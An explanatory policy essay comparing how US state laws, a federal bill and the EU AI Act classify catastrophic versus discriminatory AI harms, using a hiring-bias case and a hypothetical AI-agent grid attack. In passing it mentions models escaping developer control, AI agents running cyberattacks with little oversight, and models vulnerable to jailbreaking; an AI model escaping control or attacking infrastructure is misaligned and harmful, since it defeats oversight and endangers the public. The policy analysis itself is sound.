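# Catastrophic and non-catastrophic AI harms in policymaking: irreversibility, recoverability and when to act

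## Why policymakers sort AI harms into classes

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) sort its harms into classes, and they act earlier and with stronger measures against some classes than others. Recent policies often separate catastrophic harms, such as a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI, from other harms such as biased hiring software, fraud and invasions of privacy. Recent US laws and bills set the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

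People who defend the line between catastrophic and lesser AI harms usually consider reversibility as well as size. They tend to assume that nobody can undo a catastrophe, while a court or regulator can remedy lesser harms afterwards. If that assumption holds, it is a good reason to act early against catastrophes and to wait for proof before acting on other harms. But how well it holds varies a lot from harm to harm.

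By late 2026 general-purpose AI systems produce text, images, audio and working software, and act as agents that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Employers use AI to sort job applicants, and criminals use it to break into networks. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says general-purpose systems "are already causing real-world harm" and warns of further risks that have not yet materialised. Policymakers are sorting harms that they have mostly not measured, because there is little data on how common or severe most of them are, as Computer Weekly notes in its account of the report.

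### Hazard, harm and risk

A harm is damage that has happened, and a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Perset and Aranda (2024) compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper, and based their AI vocabulary on this distinction. An "AI incident" is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An "AI hazard" is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss.

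Risk combines how likely a harm is (probability) with how bad it would be (severity). In Perset and Aranda's example, a chemical plant with a given chance of exploding poses a greater risk in a densely populated area, because more people are within range.

The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm:

expected harm = probability × severity

A hypothetical risk that is certain to do $10 million of damage every year has the same average annual cost as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spread their effort in proportion, which would give the two risks the same budget. But a regulator has grounds for treating them differently. The yearly losses leave a record that people can learn from,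 insurers can price them, and a court can order someone to pay for them. There are no earlier cases of the rare loss to learn from, and the company at fault may go bankrupt long before it has paid $10 billion.

That difference matters when choosing between two kinds of rule. Before-the-fact rules (licences, safety tests, bans) are meant to prevent a harm, while after-the-fact rules (lawsuits, fines, compensation) respond to it. After-the-fact rules deter people only to the extent that they expect to be caught and to be able to pay. A government takes precautionary action when it restricts an activity before anyone has established that the activity will cause harm. The best-known justification for doing this is the precautionary principle.

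Perset and Aranda also grade incidents by severity, but their grades do not follow the split between catastrophic and everyday harm. Both disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights can make an incident "serious", but the disruption has to be "serious and irreversible", while the violation only has to be serious. Read literally, the infrastructure clause excludes a blackout that engineers fully repair within a week, however many homes lose power, though a single death during the blackout would still make the incident serious. The highest grade is "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This grade depends more on recoverability than on size, since a blackout that overwhelms a poor region could be an inconvenience in a rich one.

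### Two cases

Two examples help make these ideas concrete. In the hiring case, many employers screen applicants with the same system, which rejects members of one group more often than it should. In the grid case, attackers use AI agents to take control of a regional power grid.

The hiring case is an example of algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system produces unjustifiably worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar case, using data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played short online games. For each job, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to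 1. A score under 0.5 meant "do not recommend", after which a human was unlikely to look at the application.

US enforcement guidance uses a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If the ratio of one group's selection rate to that of the most-selected group is under 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant, there is "adverse impact", which can prompt an investigation. Across the whole dataset, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But the guidance applies the test job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

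When employers share one vendor, they may all reject the same applicant, a harm that a single prejudiced employer could not cause. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected by chance if the decisions were independent. When the researchers simulated everyone applying everywhere, at least one model recommended each applicant, so the people rejected from all ten were not unfit for every job. An applicant would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected from every position to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

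All of that predates the use of large language models in recruitment, and the newer tools may be worse in this respect. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice hiring questions and found that the rate of systemic exclusion reached 17.3%, against 5.6% for base models (models with only their initial training on text). The rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Because test prompts are not real vacancies, the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how many people are losing jobs to it.

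Neither dataset shows whether the rejections were *unjustified*, as they must be for case A to count as discrimination. An adverse-impact ratio is a reason to investigate further, but an employer may have a good justification. Courts are only starting to hear these arguments. In June, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss claims of hiring bias against the software company Workday. The plaintiff alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

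The grid case is a scenario. Electricity is critical infrastructure, like water, payments and hospitals, because much else stops working when it fails. The nearest real events are described in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December ("super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI). The FBI warns that since at least October, attackers have run largely automated campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Their tools speed up an intrusion from the first reconnaissance to the theft of data. Signs of these attacks include very fast decisions, quick rewriting of failed requests, and immediate use of any newly discovered password. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reported that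 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure organisations.

Stealing data from a network falls far short of controlling a power grid, and there are only estimates of how likely AI is to cause the more serious kind of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they saw one another's reasons and revised their ratings. Those who rated "weapons and cyberattacks" put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 21% on average, or 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective measures. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

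The 21% estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The category also covers biological and autonomous weapons, and a regional blackout might never come near a million deaths. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom may have volunteered because they were worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes (one set the threshold at 800 million deaths). So a regulator who can count rejections in the hiring case has to decide which experts to believe in the grid case.

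### What the class decides

The way a government classifies an AI harm affects, among other things, which body deals with it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias, which other programmes in the department would handle, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Under that arrangement, the grid case goes to the institute, which tests AI models and works with defence scientists, while the hiring case goes to a programme that supports the development of remedies.

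Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned" by the exclusion of bias (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Kyle's stated reason was that the government's institute should study the most serious risks. But his list includes fraud, and most frauds are small and common, and their victims can be compensated. He seems to have separated crime from unfairness more than large harms from small ones.

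The class a harm is put in also tends to determine when policymakers act. They try to prevent a grid takeover, and the FBI is already telling organisations how to defend themselves. In the hiring case, the usual American remedy is a lawsuit by someone who has already been turned down for the job. But policymakers can act early on hiring too, as New York City did with Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool.

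Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a plaintiff can win without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, the plaintiff has to identify a particular practice that causes the disparity, and the burden of proof then shifts to the employer to show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), says the question is whether the screening device measures what the job requires. Identifying the practice is the hard part for a rejected applicant, because the evidence is on a vendor's servers, and Bommasani and colleagues needed a formal data agreement to see it.

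In the grid case, nobody would dispute that a takeover is a harm. If a government wants to act beforehand, the question is whether a particular AI system would make one feasible. Lawmakers can require the government to prove that it would, or the developer to prove that it would not. Where evidence is scarce, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

Enforcement can change without a change in the statute. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC's retreat from claims based on statistical disparities makes it harder for the agency to challenge hiring algorithms. Ogletree Deakins notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring such claims.

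Last, a harm's class affects how much cost a government will impose. Many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and mandatory measures would probably follow. For harms outside the top class, regulators more often weigh each measure against its cost. But severity alone is a poor guide to spending. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did not rate how well any countermeasure works, and money may do more good when spent on a moderate harm with a cheap fix than on a severe one with no known fix.

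### The Singapore question

In December 2023, 42 delegates met for three days at the Singapore Conference on AI and wrote twelve questions (Ministry of Communications and Information, 2023, *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI*). The questions do not necessarily represent the views of the organisers or of any one delegate, according to the foreword (SCAI, 2023). Question 9 is how to mitigate "catastrophic risks and ongoing harms" together, given that opinions differ on their severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability.

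Severity is easy to judge when harm is measured in deaths or dollars. But the rubric for the expert survey also had to cover harms such as "authoritarian lock-in", which the researchers conceded might not be equivalent to a million deaths. They had also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The Singapore delegates listed agreement on what counts as a "catastrophe" among the main difficulties. It remains an open question where to draw the line for catastrophe, and whether discrimination falls below it because it is a smaller harm or a different kind of wrong.

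The survey's experts disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes, which have little historical precedent. Policymakers cannot count on more data arriving in time, so someone has to decide how likely a catastrophe must be, and on what evidence, before a restriction is justified. This threshold for acting combines severity, probability and evidence. The delegates also asked who should make the decision.

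Time sensitivity covers both when a harm might occur and when it becomes too late to prevent. SCAI delegates wanted warning signs and thresholds set in advance so that governments would act before problems became dire. These included computing power, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, job losses and lawsuits. Attackers using AI agents that make decisions at machine speed may leave a grid operator very little time to respond, while a biased hiring system can keep rejecting people for years as a lawsuit proceeds.

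Recoverability is how fully, how fast and at what cost a person, system or society can regain what it lost. A harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state, or can do so only at prohibitive cost or after a very long time. The hiring case and the grid case each involve both repairable and irreversible harm, though I think people in the policy debate mostly call the first "repairable" and the second "irreversible" without much argument. Engineers can restart a grid but cannot bring back anyone who died while it was down. If one system shut someone out of work for three years, a court can award back pay but cannot restore the lost time. The delegates' own example of an irreversible harm was widespread addiction to a technology, with no single party responsible. A law that counts deaths and dollars from one incident would have trouble covering that kind of harm.

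## How many deaths or dollars make a catastrophe

American lawmakers define an AI catastrophe mainly by how many people it kills or seriously injures, or how much property it destroys. California, New York and Illinois have enacted almost identical definitions, and a bill in Congress would set a similar one nationwide. All four definitions derive from an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

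### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, was about "critical harm". Under the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), to give the bill its full title, this meant any of four things, if a very large and expensive AI model caused or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
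- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- the same losses from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime for a human, such as one requiring intent or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

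The drafters did not define "mass casualties," so the only numerical threshold was $500 million, which would have risen with inflation every year. The last item was a catch-all for unforeseen harms.

This definition mattered because SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. In *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that these requirements were "not onerous", partly because the ban would apply only in extreme cases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

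A narrower successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its term is "catastrophic risk". Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), that is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two losses:

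- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The loss must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

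The number 50 was a late change. When the same committee analysed the bill in July 2025, in *SB 53* (2025), the definition required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The loss could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a model that only assisted in someone else's cyberattack could meet the test. By the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, the number was 50. But the definition no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct", and it counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out unsupervised.

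Legislators broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold, while narrowing almost everything else in it. The second analysis lists 13 changes they made to address opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not include the lower threshold, and the findings at the start of the law contain no reason for it.

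The edits to the surrounding words probably matter more than the number. Suppose criminals use one AI system to steal $20 million from each of 100 companies. A court could treat this as one $2 billion scheme under the July wording, but under the final wording it looks like 100 separate thefts, each far below the threshold.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, with a higher casualty threshold. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The bill prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of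 critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its definition now matches the one in California's SB 53 almost word for word. Like SB 53, the amended law relies on transparency and reporting rather than restrictions on deployment.

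Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same casualty and dollar figures and the same three causes.

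Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, Subramanyam also wanted the bill to include new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

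| Measure | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Events that count together | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | a series of cyberattacks | vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | single incident | in force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | single incident | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
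| SB 315 (Illinois) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | single incident | takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | single incident | bill; no House floor vote by mid-September 2026 |

The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the state laws mainly in its list of causes. It adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons that a model might help someone build, without defining the term. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". A model that gave a terrorist modest help that was not publicly available would therefore meet the federal wording but might not meet California's.

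### Two cases and four filters

A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act only if the loss is large enough, results from a single incident, has a cause listed in the text and falls outside the exclusions. The model involved must also be a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The hiring case meets almost none of the criteria. The vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied used small models, so it would not reach the first filter. A newer hiring tool built on a frontier language model might, but no one has died, and a missed job offer is hard to describe as damage to property. The harm also comes from thousands of separate decisions. Even if a court treated them all as one incident and valued the lost wages at $2 billion, the case would still fail because discrimination is not on the list of causes.

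The grid case might not qualify under SB 53 because of its cause, even though an attack on infrastructure is a standard example of an AI catastrophe. It could meet the size requirement if enough people died or enough equipment was destroyed, and a single takeover is presumably a single incident. But if the human attackers choose the targets and supervise their AI agents, it is not an attack with "no meaningful human oversight", so SB 53's second cause would not apply. The agents have not escaped control either, because they are doing what their users want. SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered the attack. The FRONTIER Act might cover it if a court considered the attackers' software a cyber weapon and the model had given them help that was not publicly available.

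This gap is smaller before an attack than after one. Under the laws, developers assess what their models might foreseeably do, and a model that can take over a grid under supervision can probably do much of the same work without it. A developer would be unwise to assume that every attacker will keep a human in charge. After an attack, lawyers could argue at length about how much supervision the model had.

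The attackers' choice of model also matters. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that models below the computing threshold are not necessarily safe. They cited the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fell below the threshold. US government testing had found these models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) than similar American models.

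Under the exclusions, a developer does not have to count risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, or from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It can also leave out harm from a combination of software if its model did not materially contribute to that harm. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all exclude falls in the value of equity. If an attack on the grid destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the value of the utility's shares by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count.

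None of the statutes defines "single incident" in its list of terms. If attackers use the same software flaw to black out three cities in one night, that sounds like one incident, but it is less clear if they hit one city a month. The FBI's description of automated campaigns against many organisations suggests that this problem is realistic. The single-incident requirement also leaves out slow harms that build up without any one event.

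### Are 50 deaths worth $1 billion?

US agencies already compare deaths with dollars when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the "value of a statistical life", which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's figure is $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. This is what 100,000 people would together pay to prevent one expected death if each would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

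At that value, 50 deaths come to $685 million, about two-thirds of the $1 billion threshold, which is equivalent to 73 deaths. The earlier figure of 100 deaths comes to $1.37 billion, so legislators moved the death threshold from somewhat above the dollar threshold to somewhat below it. Both figures are fairly close to $1 billion, given how uncertain these valuations are. The thresholds in the expert survey described earlier, a million deaths or $100 billion, are much less consistent with each other, since they imply $100,000 per death.

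Injuries are a bigger anomaly. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a death. By the department's values, 51 serious injuries come to about $73 million, yet they meet SB 53's threshold. An incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $990 million of property would cost about $1.66 billion in total but would not meet it, because the law tests casualties and property damage separately.

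Before an incident, the difference between 49 deaths and 51 hardly matters, because nobody can predict casualties that precisely, and a model that could foreseeably contribute to 49 deaths could usually contribute to a few more. The threshold is harder to apply after an incident, when developers have to decide whether to report it. California also requires a report if a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes even one death or injury. But if a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 49 people, with no theft or loss of control, the developer would have to report it only if it was "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A regulator could say that the risk had materialised even though fewer people died than feared, while the developer could reply that the harm was too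 small to count as catastrophic.

An outage that costs a region $5 billion and ends within three days, with no deaths, might not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The law's money test covers "damage to, or loss of, property". Burnt-out transformers and spoiled food fit that description, but a factory's lost production and an hourly worker's lost wages probably do not, and these could make up most of the cost. Singer and Phillips-Robins summarise the test as "economic damages", which would put the outage at five times the threshold.

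If the property damage did exceed $1 billion, the outage would count however quickly engineers repaired it. None of these definitions mentions reversibility, whereas Perset and Aranda's definition of a serious incident counts disruption to infrastructure only if it is irreversible. A single death is permanent but does not meet California's definition of a catastrophe. Lawmakers have written a test of size and cause, although the line is usually defended on the grounds that catastrophes are permanent.

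Unfair treatment of a million people who all survive would fail the test too, and so would unfair treatment of 10 million. The definition covers only a few kinds of event, so the 50-death line does not imply that mass discrimination is less serious than 51 injuries.

### How companies choose which risks to track

Before these laws, AI companies had published frameworks for deciding which dangers to test for, and some considered whether harm was reversible. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI would track a risk closely only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could already do with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 used much the same test, but did not require the risk to be measurable.

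A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it at once or if it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it. A sudden blackout qualifies even if the power is back by morning, and so does a slow disaster that nobody can stop. The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and fixable. Reversibility therefore doesn't affect whether a sudden harm qualifies, and most of the dangers on the companies' lists, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, can be sudden.

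The criterion, read literally, does not exclude the hiring case, since a rejected applicant feels the rejection immediately. The hiring case is excluded because the harm is not severe enough. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Meta gave no number and described catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.

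OpenAI's threshold was far higher than California's. A grid attack that killed 200 people would have fallen well short of OpenAI's threshold, but its death toll would have been four times SB 53's casualty threshold. Now that SB 53 is in force, large developers must explain how they assess risks that meet the statutory definition, whatever threshold they would have chosen themselves.

Meta's list also went beyond the law by including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome. This kind of harm usually consists of many thefts from many people, so it might never produce a single incident that causes $1 billion in damage. Companies can change these criteria when they like, but SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

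### The case for a bright line

A fixed number helps developers, who have to decide before release whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and can plan around "more than 50 people" more easily than around "grave harms of comparable severity". It also lets regulators with limited staff concentrate on a few dangers. And it reassures smaller companies and their allies that a law about biological weapons will not become a law about all software, which was a major worry in California. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, and accepted that it might need further legislation if their models became dangerous.

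Precise thresholds do little harm when the duties attached to them are light. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their plans, follow them and report serious incidents, so if its threshold is slightly wrong, the public misses some of those plans and reports. The same error would be more serious under SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, or under the FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

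However, the definition is less precise than its numerical thresholds make it seem. The statutes give no probability at which a risk becomes "material", and they do not define "serious injury" or "meaningful human oversight". Even specialists have described the definition inaccurately. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty threshold and the three causes as alternatives, though SB 53 requires both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act gives the threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, while the bill requires more than 50.

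A more serious objection is that a high threshold deprives regulators of the evidence they need to decide where the threshold should be. Catastrophes are rare, so regulators have to learn mostly from smaller incidents and near misses. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that California's SB 53 sets a much higher bar for reportable incidents than earlier drafts did, which reduces the burden on companies but may make it harder for governments to address future harms. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft.

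The FRONTIER Act would fix much of this without changing the 50-death threshold. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was injured. This seems a better design because a report is a small burden compared with a restriction, so weaker evidence can be enough to require a report.

The casualty and dollar thresholds will be hard to adjust. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. Federal officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not those for casualties or damage. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's adjustment for inflation. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now, so the law will gradually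 cover smaller property losses while its casualty threshold stays the same.

If the FRONTIER Act passed in its current form, whether a risk counts as catastrophic would also determine which government may act. States could no longer impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier models. A state that thought 20 deaths should count as a catastrophe would probably have to persuade Congress. But states would keep their generally applicable laws and could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, including employers' use of hiring software.

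## Where laws and agencies place discrimination

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI uses mainly by what they put at risk: people's health, safety, or fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Act has no casualty threshold, so a hiring tool used by only one employer can be in the same class as software that keeps a power grid running safely.

### The EU AI Act's classes

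The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk for AI systems under the AI Act. The Act bans uses at the top level, puts strict conditions on "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for some others (a chatbot's users should know it is a machine) and sets no rules for the rest. Most AI in Europe, including spam filters, is at the lowest level.

The EU has banned nine AI practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and using people's biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. Bans are the EU's strongest measure, and they apply before anyone proves harm in a particular case. The EU uses them mostly to protect rights, and none concerns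 weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

High-risk systems are legal, but providers must meet conditions before selling them. They have to assess and reduce risks, use data good enough to minimise discriminatory outcomes, keep logs and documentation, and allow for human oversight. Systems used for hiring and credit scoring are high-risk. Policing systems fall into one of the top two levels, depending on how police use them.

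| Use of AI | Class | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether an individual will commit a crime | banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Evaluating the reliability of evidence | high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting CVs for recruitment | high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring people for credit | high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
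| Safety components of critical infrastructure | high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | high-risk | 2 August 2028 |

Both police bans are narrower than they appear in the table. The ban on crime prediction covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and police may use live facial recognition in a few situations, such as searching for a missing person.

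The high-risk rules for hiring, credit and policing were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk rules applying to it, though ordinary European equality law still would.

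The same regulation makes bias easier to find. Checking whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires knowing which applicants belong to it, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union has now extended the exception, with strict safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, but the extension does not require any of them to check for bias.

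General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect may be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate such risks, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine them since August 2026.

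The hiring case and the grid case therefore come under different parts of the Act. The Act classes the hiring tool as high-risk because of what employers use it for. The attackers' agents are not a safety component of anything, so the main safeguard against the grid attack is the developer's duty to assess the underlying model. There was a long argument over whether that duty also covers discrimination.

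### A presumption about reversibility

The Commission can add a new use to the high-risk list if it is in an area the list already covers, such as employment, and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. Article 7 of the Act gives eleven criteria for comparing the risks. They include how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, whether it disproportionately affects a particular group, and whether people can realistically opt out.

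One criterion, in Article 7(2)(i), is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it. But the Commission must not treat an outcome as easy to correct or reverse if it harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The clause settles by definition a question that people in the policy debate usually treat as one of fact. Suppose a hiring system unlawfully rejects a woman on Monday because of her sex, and the employer notices and invites her to an interview on Tuesday. The Commission could not count the quick correction in the system's favour. The clause is no evidence about whether anyone can really remedy discrimination.

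The qualification also leaves the criterion with little effect. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and harms of those kinds never count as easily reversible. The Commission therefore cannot use the criterion to distinguish a mistake that takes a day to fix from one that ruins a career. In practice, the criterion stops vendors from arguing that a system needs no special rules because people can appeal its decisions.

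Another criterion is how well existing EU law provides redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". If rejected applicants' only remedy were to sue for damages, that would not be a reason to leave a hiring tool off the list.

Article 7, however, governs only changes to one list and gives rejected applicants no new rights. It applies only from December 2027, and it requires the Commission to weigh reversibility against ten other considerations, including the system's benefits.

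### What counts as a serious incident

A different rule covers harm that has already happened. Providers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents" to national authorities. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the statute, has the definition in Article 3(49). An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. Infrastructure and rights have their own clauses:

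- for infrastructure, there must be "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- for rights, it is enough that there is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

The Act's infrastructure clause is the same as the one in the OECD definition by Perset and Aranda, but only the OECD definition requires that a violation of rights be serious.

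The Act reverses the usual assumption about which harm is permanent. The Commission has to treat harm to rights as hard to reverse when it decides whether to list a use as high-risk, but a provider has to report a disruption under the infrastructure clause only if it is actually irreversible. A blackout that ends the next morning may not qualify under that clause, while an unlawfully biased hiring system can qualify under the rights clause even if the employer has since fixed it.

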